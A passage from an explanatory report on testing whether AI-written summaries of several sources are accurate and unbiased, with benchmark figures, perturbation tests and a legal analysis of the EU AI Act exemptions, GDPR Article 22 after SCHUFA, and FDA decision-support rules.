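This method works well for a sentence like "one person wanted the money spent on books", because a single reply settles it. It works badly for "B is preferred", because a piece containing only reply 1 seems to support the sentence and a piece containing only reply 3 seems to contradict it. The two could nearly cancel out, so whether the sentence passes might depend on which person wrote more forcefully.

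The usual measure for these checkers is balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported claims that the checker keeps and the share of unsupported claims that it catches. Guessing scores 50%. *HalluGuard* (2025) gives 77.4% for MiniCheck-7B, a small model built for the task. On the same benchmark in November 2026, the best published average was 79.45%, and GauntletScore reached 79.51%. Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells GauntletScore, but they froze the system before the test and released its verdicts on every claim.

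The average doesn't show how the checkers fail. GauntletScore combines several models, and the researchers also tested two of them alone on every claim. The figures are percentages.

| Checker | Supported claims kept | Unsupported claims caught | Unsupported claims caught in summaries of full news articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A alone | 89.1 | 66.6 | 36.8 |
| Model B alone | 88.4 | 66.3 | 33.3 |
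| GauntletScore | 81.9 | 77.2 | 57.9 |

The last column includes only 57 unsupported claims, but it is the closest match to a long summary with one wrong detail. Each single model missed about two-thirds of the errors in that column.

Suppose a summary makes 40 claims, four of them unsupported. At its average rates, model A would catch two or three of the four and wrongly flag about four of the other 36. More than half of its warnings would be false, and it would probably miss at least one unsupported claim.

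Claims that draw on several places are particularly hard to check, and a ranking of options draws on every source at once. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) compares a model's verdicts with the researchers' hand labels for 80 claims. The two conflicted on only five claims. In two of these cases, the model rejected a sound claim because its support was spread over several parts of the text. In the other three, it passed a claim that the text did not support.

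### Checking claims about all the sources

To check a sentence about the whole set, the checker has to repeat the count. *Evergreen* (Lee, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that first works out what kind of claim a sentence makes. "Some reviewers enjoyed the calamari" needs one example, "no reviewer mentions vegan options" needs a check of every review, "the majority" needs a proportion, and "the top-ranked branch" needs a figure for each branch. A model then labels the reviews one at a time, and ordinary database operations count, compare and rank the labels. The system also cites the reviews that show whether the claim is true, such as one that mentions vegan options when the sentence says none does.

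The researchers tested the system on 32 claims about sets of roughly 1,200 to 3,200 restaurant reviews or customer-service conversations. It judged 94% of the claims correctly with Claude Opus 4.6. The same model scored 78% when it read as much of the data as would fit in its context window and gave a verdict directly. The system cost about $5 per claim, compared with about $0.95 for the direct verdict. It still sometimes got exact counts and close rankings wrong, because a few wrong labels can change them. The reference answers came from a vote of three other models, because labelling everything by hand wasn't feasible. One of the researchers checked a sample of 104 labels and agreed with the vote on 98% of them.

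The system could not check the word "common" until the researchers defined it as 10% of reviews or more. Choosing that threshold is a decision under the two-readers test, and the summary's reader needs to see it.

### Looking for what the summary left out

To find an omission, a checker has to start from the source instead of the summary, with a particular fact in mind.

Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, made 80 pairs of meeting summaries, one with a given fact and one without it. They scored each detection method by how often it rated a summary without the fact as more suspicious than one with it, so guessing would score 50%. An entailment check, which tested whether the summary supported the fact, scored only 64%.

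Their own method changes the source but not the summary. For example, it replaces "nearly three quarters of primary schools performed well" with "nearly two thirds", then measures how far the probability a language model assigns to the summary falls. The probability should fall noticeably if the summary mentions the three quarters and change little if it leaves the figure out. The method scored 71% to 78% with one replacement per fact, depending on the model, and 76% to 83% when averaging over up to three.

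The likelihood also changed when the researchers reworded the fact but kept its meaning. Performance fell to between 59% and 62% after they subtracted this effect from the single-replacement scores, so the method responds partly to wording.

It also can't show which facts matter. For the paper on opening hours, a member of staff could list the facts that any fair summary must keep, such as the missing buses and the early closing of the car park, and check the summary for each one. With a short list, this takes a few minutes and needs no software.

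### Changing the inputs

A model may have chosen an answer for reasons its text doesn't reveal. The library can check for this by changing the replies in ways that should have a known effect, then asking for the summary again.

| Change | In the library's case | What should happen | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the sources | Put the six replies in a new order | The verdict stays the same | The model favours a position |
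| Swap the options' names | Call late opening A and Sunday opening B throughout | The verdict follows late opening to its new letter | The model favours a name |
| Duplicate a source | Paste in reply 3 again, with the same reply number | Support for Sundays does not grow | The model counts text instead of people |
| Reverse the majority | Rewrite replies 1 and 6 so that both people want Sundays | Sundays now lead by three first choices to one | The model isn't following the replies |

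Each test can catch failures that others miss. A program that always writes "B is preferred" passes every shuffle test but fails when the majority is reversed. A model whose output depends on both position and the replies might pass the reversal test but fail the shuffle test. However, a model that always leaves out the car park can pass all four tests, because they don't detect a slant that stays the same.

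To reverse the majority, the tester has to rewrite people's reasons as well as their choices. Otherwise, reply 1 will pair a request for Sundays with the old reason, that the writer works until six on weekdays. The duplicate has to be recognisable as the same reply, not an identical one from a second person. Swapping names matters most when the options appeared in the model's training data.

Answers can also vary when nothing changes, so the tester should run the original input as many times as the altered ones. If the verdict changes in 10% of the repeated runs and 12% of the shuffled ones, order is probably not the main cause of the changes. The tester also has to decide beforehand how to record a verdict. A simple way is to note which option the text favours, if any, and which it mentions first.

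### How many shuffles are enough?

If the verdict changes in a share *p* of shuffles, the chance of seeing no change in *n* independent shuffles is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest rate still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 20 shuffles, this gives 13.9%. The table also shows the limit if the verdict changes once.

| Shuffles | Highest plausible rate after no changes | Highest plausible rate after one change |
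|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 20 | 14% | 22% |
| 60 | 5% | 8% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.6% |

Twenty shuffles with no change in the verdict therefore rule out heavy dependence on order, but not a verdict that changes in one run out of eight. Dividing 3 by the number of shuffles approximates the figures in the "no changes" column closely enough for a quick check.

In the film and medical experiments described earlier, DeYoung and colleagues used 100 orders for each set of sources with most models, but only ten with GPT-4, to save money. They tested 100 different sets this way, which gives a reasonable average over many summaries. For any single set, even if ten orders produced no change, a quarter of all possible orders could still produce one. A consultation has only one set of replies, so the library needs to test many shuffles of that set, and the result won't apply to its next consultation.

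If a list is very short, the tester can try every possible order instead of using statistics. The library can do this with three options, which have only six possible orders, but six replies have 720.

### Testing one summary of the six replies

The five-sentence summary from the start of the library's consultation shows how the tests work together. The table lists what a tester should find.

| Sentence | Word search | Check against sources | Changed inputs |
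|---|---|---|---|
| Three people put late opening first; one of them would also welcome Sundays, and another makes extra pay for staff a condition. | "Three" traces to a count | Replies 1, 2 and 6 | "Three" should become "one" when the majority reverses |
| One asked for Sundays and has no use for evenings. | "One" traces to a count | Reply 3 | Should still be "one" when reply 3 appears twice |
| One would accept either. | "One" traces to a count | Reply 5 | Should not change |
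| One wanted the money spent on books. | "One" traces to a count | Reply 4 | Should not change |
| Overall, B is preferred. | "Overall" and "preferred" trace to nothing | No reply and no calculation | Unpredictable, because no rule says when it should change |

The fifth sentence fails before the library has spent any money. An entailment checker might still pass it because of reply 1, which is a reason to run the word search as well.

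Suppose the library then shuffles the replies 20 times, and the fifth sentence names B every time. This is weak evidence that the order of the replies doesn't affect the result, but the sentence still fails because another defensible way of counting gives a tie, which the model could overlook in every shuffle. The library could replace the sentence with "By first choices, late opening leads, with three of the six replies". The new sentence also ranks the options, but it states the counting rule, and anyone can repeat the count behind it.

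### Keeping the best draft, or none

If a draft fails, one can ask for another, and DeYoung and colleagues turned this into a procedure. A program computes what the verdict should be, the summarising model writes five varied drafts, and a second model measures the verdict in each. The program then keeps the draft whose verdict is closest to the computed one.

For films, one model estimated the target by classifying every review as positive or negative, and a second model scored how favourable each draft was. For *You Don't Mess with the Zohan*, which 37% of critics liked, the five drafts scored between 0.24 and 0.43, and the closest to the target scored 0.41.

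This raised the correlation between summaries and critics' verdicts from 0.78 to 0.88 for PRIMERA and from 0.90 to 0.92 for GPT-4. Part of the gain was automatic, because the same model that chose the drafts also scored the results. As a separate check, two of the researchers compared 100 pairs of PRIMERA's summaries without knowing which was which. They significantly preferred the sentiment of the chosen drafts, but they had drawn the pairs from those in which the two versions differed most.

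For medical reviews, the program took a majority vote of the trials on whether the treatment had a significant effect. It then kept the most probable draft that agreed with the vote, and abstained if none did. With GPT-4, it abstained on 45% of the reviews. On the rest, accuracy stayed at 64.0% and the F1 score rose slightly, from 0.628 to 0.653. Accuracy improved more with Flan-T5-Base, a much smaller model, rising from 68.3% to 72.3% with abstention on 36% of reviews.

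The gain is small for a procedure that abstains on nearly half the reviews. The weak point is RobotReviewer, the error-prone program used to read both the trials and the drafts. If it misclassifies careful wording as a finding of no effect, as it did with the ibuprofen review, the procedure will discard the careful draft and keep a blunter one. The majority vote adds further errors, because several small trials can each fall short of significance and still show a clear effect when combined.

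The library's version would be easier to trust because code derives the target from the replies, and a measuring model only has to identify which option a draft favours. If all five drafts favour the wrong option, the library can print the counts without a paragraph.

### What do human reviewers catch?

A person who sees only the summary can ask where "overall" came from but can't notice that the summary leaves out the car park. A plausible summary may not raise doubts. In the experiment on product reviews, people who read flattering summaries were much more willing to buy, but nobody had asked them to look for slant.

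Giving reviewers the source helps, but they still miss errors. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) re-examined two sets of news summaries that human annotators had already checked against the articles. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash checked the summaries again, and two adjudicators reviewed the cases where the annotators and the two models did not all agree. In the smaller set, the adjudicators found unsupported content in 16 of the roughly 113 summaries the annotators had passed.

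The true number could be higher, because nobody re-examined summaries on which the annotators and both models agreed, so errors that all three missed were never found. It could also be lower, because the adjudicators saw the models' written reasons before deciding, and a persuasive reason may have swayed them. Before discussion, the adjudicators disagreed with each other on 12% of the disputed cases in one set and 17% in the other. A missing fact or a slight change of emphasis is presumably harder to spot than the unsupported wording checked here.

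An organisation can test how well its reviewers catch mistakes by planting some. The library might remove the car park from some summaries, change "questions" to "alarm" in others, and count how many of the changes its staff report. The arithmetic for shuffles also applies here, so staff who catch all 20 planted mistakes could still be missing one in seven mistakes overall.

### When the checker shares the writer's mistake

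Using a second model as the reviewer is inexpensive, but it helps less if the two models misread the same things. If the summarising model takes reply 6 as an unconditional vote for B, a checker that misreads the reply in the same way will miss the error. If both are copies of one model, the checker may also favour text resembling its own, which Oukelmoun and colleagues list among the drawbacks of using large models as judges.

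Models from different companies can share errors too. In the study by Atasoy and colleagues, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini agreed with each other but not with the annotators on 84 disputed summaries. The adjudicators sided with the models on 70 of them. Both models were wrong on the other 14, and in 13 of those cases they had passed a summary with unsupported content. Although two checkers shared these errors, rather than a writer and a checker, they show why a second approval adds less than it seems to.

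Agreement between models is still some evidence that they are right. Hobbs and Hinson report that when the two single models in GauntletScore were both confident that a claim had support, they were right 98.7% of the time. But this covered only a fifth of the claims, probably the easier ones.

It is safer not to show the checker the summary. The library can give a different model the six replies, have it label each one separately, and use code to compare the new counts with those in the summary. The second model might still misread reply 6, but the summary's wording can't cause the mistake, and a person can compare the two sets of labels in a minute or two.

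## When does the law treat a summary as part of a decision?

If a summary wrongly lists late opening as the favourite, the library can correct it, and no individual has lost a job or a right. A mistake can do more harm when the sources describe a person applying for work, a loan or asylum. European and American law then impose duties that depend partly on how close the software's output comes to a decision.

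Suppose 200 people apply for one job. A tool summarises each application in three sentences and lists the applications "strongest first". A recruiter reads down the list and chooses ten people to interview, but the order of the list is already a decision under the two-readers test.

### The exemption in the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, allows "high-risk" systems but sets extra requirements for them on matters such as accuracy and human oversight. Some of these systems are parts of products such as lifts or medical devices. The others serve uses on a closed list in the Act's Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, public benefits, migration and the courts. Consultations on library opening hours aren't on the list, so a tool that summarises them isn't high-risk, even if it ranks the options badly.

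Article 6(3) exempts a system on the list if it is meant to do only one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as turning free text into structured data or finding duplicates;
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished, for example by polishing a text;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the original assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
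- prepare for an assessment, for example by indexing or searching documents.

These tasks qualify because they normally have no material influence on the outcome. A system that profiles people can never use the exemption. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work.

The company that provides the system decides for itself whether the exemption applies. It has to document its reasons before selling the system and register the system in an EU database. The authorities can overrule the company, and can fine it if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules.

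Words like "narrow" and "preparatory" leave a lot of room for argument. The European Commission tries to settle some of it with examples in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the consultation on the draft closed in July and the Commission had not adopted a final version by 20 November. The examples below could therefore change.

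### Which summaries would be exempt?

The draft distinguishes general input from an evaluation of the case. Giving an official the relevant legal provisions is preparation for an assessment, while recommending an outcome for a particular applicant plays a decisive role in it. The table shows how the European Commission applies this distinction to tools that summarise, sort or rank.

| Area | Exempt | High-risk |
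|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Organising the information in CVs so that recruiters can search it | Ranking applicants, or labelling them "high fit" or "low fit" |
| Asylum and visas | Transcribing or translating interviews, or writing neutral summaries of them | Assessing whether an applicant's story is plausible |
| Courts | Summarising published judgments in a search database | Suggesting which precedents apply to the facts of a case |

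Software may generally sort documents by a fixed label, but not by merit. It can put visa documents into folders such as "identity documents" and "travel itinerary", but it would probably lose the exemption for a narrow procedural task if it marked them "useful" or "less useful". It can show an asylum official where the wording of two statements differs, but not judge whether the difference damages the applicant's credibility. This distinction is similar to the earlier one between extraction and ranking.

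Summaries are harder to classify. The draft exempts neutral summaries of asylum interviews because they are preparatory, but a tool loses the exemption if it adds anything the applicant did not say, assesses credibility, or links the statements to the legal framework. A tool would therefore keep the exemption if it wrote "The applicant described two arrests", but lose it if it added "which may amount to persecution", because persecution is part of the legal test for refugee status.

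None of these three limits deals with omissions. Oddly, the draft is stricter about software that only files documents, which must not leave anything out or rank documents by importance, whereas a summary has to leave things out. Asylum summaries that played down some applicants' needs, as Gemma's care summaries did with women's, might add nothing, assess nobody's credibility and mention no law, yet still affect the result. An authority could answer that such summaries aren't neutral or materially influence the outcome, but it would have to detect the slant first.

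There is still a reasonable case for exempting neutral summaries, because officials also take selective notes and can go back to the transcript. The exemption would be easier to defend if it required each sentence of a summary to cite the relevant passage of the transcript. The summaries in the British asylum pilot lacked these citations.

In the draft, the European Commission is more cautious about courts. Software that transcribes a hearing isn't on the high-risk list, but the Commission warns that this could change if the software also summarises or selects the key arguments. This is probably because the list covers tools that help judges research and interpret facts, and picking out the key arguments is close to that. A system that finds the relevant legal points in several sources and summarises them is likely to be high-risk. One that builds a timeline of events from the evidence isn't,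 as long as it doesn't evaluate the evidence or draw conclusions from it.

### What if nobody intended the ranking?

Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, which the provider sets out in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. This test is hard to apply to implicit decisions because they are usually unintended. Suppose a company sells a tool for neutral asylum summaries, and one in twenty summaries calls the applicant's account "inconsistent". The company could say that this is an occasional error in an exempt system, while an authority could say that a system that assesses credibility isn't exempt, however the company describes it. The draft doesn't give an error rate that would settle the dispute, but the tests in the previous section would at least show how often the tool does this.

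A provider can't avoid the rules just by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its advertisements show a recruiter using the system to rank CVs. The European Commission says that if a company presents a general-purpose system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose includes those uses. An employer may also take on the provider's duties if it turns a system sold for another purpose into a tool for ranking applicants.

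### Does it help to add a person or split the tool?

The European Commission rejects the general defence, which many organisations would offer, that their tool only advises and a person decides. A tool for ranking applicants has the same purpose when a recruiter is involved, and the AI Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The person's role matters only as evidence that the tool's own task is narrow or preparatory, or that the tool improves work the person had already finished.

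The draft starts with a tool's intended purpose. A tool meant for ranking applicants is therefore on the list before anyone has used it, and it stays there even if a recruiter ignores its rankings. In its note on employers, Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) describes the main consideration as the tool's actual influence on employment decisions, which is a useful way to think about the exemption.

Splitting a tool into parts doesn't necessarily exempt it either. The draft treats several AI systems as one if they work together and their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. Otherwise a company could build a ranking tool from parts that each look harmless. The draft's example is a system for judges with many similar cases. One part extracts the facts of each claim and groups similar claims, another finds earlier decisions, and a third suggests text for the judgment. The first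 part would be exempt if it were used on its own, but it isn't exempt as part of this system.

A procedural or preparatory part can keep its exemption if it is separable and doesn't feed or structure outputs that materially influence the case. Software that only schedules interviews would probably qualify. The extraction step from the earlier split design probably wouldn't if the records it produces are used to rank applicants. Moving the ranking into ordinary code doesn't make the whole system low-risk.

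A tool can be high-risk even when the employer supplies the rule. In another of the draft's examples, a high-risk tool searches online profiles and produces a shortlist using criteria that recruiters enter, such as years of experience and technical skills.

The exemption for improving finished work allows a safer arrangement, in which the recruiter ranks the applicants and a model then tidies up the written reasons. This saves much less time, but it is close to pure realisation because the model must not change the result or redo the ranking.

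Code that works without a model may fall outside the Act. The European Commission notes that a voting-advice questionnaire with fixed scoring wouldn't count as an AI system. An AI system designed to ask about a voter's views and recommend the closest party would be high-risk, because the high-risk list includes systems meant to influence how people vote. A general chatbot that clearly refuses to give voting advice wouldn't be high-risk. A tool like StemWijzer could therefore avoid the high-risk rules if its matching uses only fixed scoring.

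### When do the duties begin?

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including recruitment, asylum and courts, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as lifts and medical devices. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) gave the same dates on 3 December 2026.

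Legal 500 reports that a system already in use before the relevant date comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A recruitment tool that an employer starts using in 2027 could therefore avoid the high-risk duties for years if its design doesn't change significantly, though data protection law would apply from the first day.

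### When a score counts as a decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Where an organisation relies on the contract or consent exception, the person must at least be able to give their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

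The word "solely" seems to allow the same defence as before, that a person makes the final decision. The Court of Justice narrowed that defence in December 2023, in case C-634/21, usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. When she asked for the data behind it, SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined how scoring worked, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It said it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

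The Court held that calculating the score can be an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. It relied on the German court's finding that a bank refuses a consumer loan in almost every case where the score is too low. It was also worried about a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The agency would then have no duty to explain the decision, since the bank had made it, and the bank couldn't explain how the score was calculated because it hadn't seen the calculation.

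A written summary could play the same role. Suppose a lender replaces the score with a paragraph that says "repeated late payments suggest this applicant may struggle to repay", and staff refuse almost everyone whose paragraph includes such a sentence. The result for the applicant is the same. If a number counts as a decision because of its effect on the lender, it would be strange to exclude a sentence with the same effect.

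But SCHUFA was about a probability, and a court could reasonably treat a summary differently. A low score gives a lender little to weigh, whereas two members of staff might reach different conclusions from a summary that lists two late payments, their dates and a recent pay rise. The reasoning in SCHUFA therefore seems to apply much more easily to a summary containing a verdict that staff usually follow than to one that reports facts. A factual summary might still be covered if it regularly left out facts in the applicant's favour and staff never looked further, but that would be harder to prove.

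SCHUFA also involved two organisations. If an employer runs its own tool, the gap that worried the Court is smaller, because one organisation has both the tool's output and the final say. The question is then whether the employer's staff really decide. European data protection authorities expect a reviewer to consider the relevant data and to have the authority and competence to change the result. A recruiter who clicks "approve" on every suggestion wouldn't meet that standard.

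### How American rules treat lists of options

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has drawn a line for medical software that puts ranked lists on the permitted side. Under a 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, software that supports health professionals isn't a medical device if it meets four conditions:

- it doesn't analyse medical images or signals from devices such as heart monitors;
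- it displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines;
- it supports professionals, rather than patients, in decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment;
- it lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

The FDA explains how it applies these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance it revised in January 2026. Software can list a patient's treatment options and put them in order of priority. In the 2022 version, the FDA treated a single specific recommendation as failing one of the conditions. It now says it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives one recommendation because only one option is clinically appropriate, as long as the software meets the other conditions. Such software may still legally be a device.

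The FDA's change makes sense for doctors, since padding a list with unsuitable drugs would help nobody. But narrowing the list to one appropriate option is still a choice in the sense used here. Suppose three antibiotics could treat an infection, and the software rules out two because the patient's record mentions an allergy. That entry might be a mistake from years ago. A doctor who sees only the third drug can't catch the mistake, but showing the rejected drugs and the reason would let the doctor ask the patient. The condition on independent review therefore matters even more when the list has only one item.

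The FDA accepts ranking in a setting where the Commission would often call it high-risk. This may be justified because a doctor has medical training, can examine the patient and has another source for most of what the software claims, while a recruiter with 200 applications has little else to go on and uses the ranking partly to avoid reading them.

### One tool, three tests

The FDA doesn't regulate recruitment, so the last column of the table applies its reasoning by analogy. The other two columns are interpretations of the draft guidelines and of SCHUFA, and a court might disagree with either.

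| What the tool does with the 200 applications | AI Act, under the draft | Article 22 after SCHUFA | The FDA's approach, by analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies qualifications and dates into a table, in order of arrival | Probably exempt | Unlikely to be a decision | Acceptable, because it only displays information |
| Writes a neutral summary of each, in order of arrival | Possibly exempt, like the asylum summaries | A decision only if the wording largely settles who gets an interview | Acceptable if the recruiter can check the original |
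| Lists the summaries "strongest first" | High-risk | Depends on how closely recruiters follow the order | Acceptable if the recruiter can review the basis for the order |
| Names one person to hire | High-risk | A decision if the employer nearly always follows it | Too far, unless only one person is suitable |

The AI Act gives the clearest answer on the "strongest first" version. The European Commission's general page on the law, *AI Act*, lists CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use, and the draft guidelines also put tools that rank applicants or place some ahead of others in that category. The tool probably also profiles people, because it uses personal data to judge how well they would do the job. If so, it couldn't use the exemption even if it had little influence on recruiters.

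The legal status of the neutral version is less certain than the table suggests. The draft has no example of a recruitment tool that writes neutral summaries, but it classifies tools that produce "competence profiles that condition shortlisting" as high-risk. In a summary, "managed a team of six for four years" is a fact from the application, whereas "strong leadership experience" is closer to a competence profile.

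Under Article 22, the answer can differ between applicants on the same list. Suppose the recruiter reads the first 40 summaries carefully, opens the original applications and chooses ten people. A person has made a real decision about those 40. The other 160 lose their chance of an interview because of their place on the list, and nobody has read about them. For them, the ranking looks much like a low credit score, and the employer would struggle to argue that a person had rejected them.

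Under the FDA's approach, the outcome would depend on what "strongest" means. If the tool reports that it sorted applicants by years of relevant experience and links each figure to a line in the CV, the recruiter can check the order and disagree with it. If it adds only a fluent paragraph about each person's strengths, the recruiter can check the facts in the paragraph but not whether they produced the ranking.

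The employer could require the recruiter to read all 200 applications before looking at the list. That would greatly strengthen the employer's position under Article 22, because a person would have considered every applicant. It wouldn't change the tool's status under the AI Act, since its purpose would still be to rank applicants. Removing the ranking and showing neutral summaries in order of arrival could help under both laws, as long as the recruiter doesn't stop reading after the first 40.
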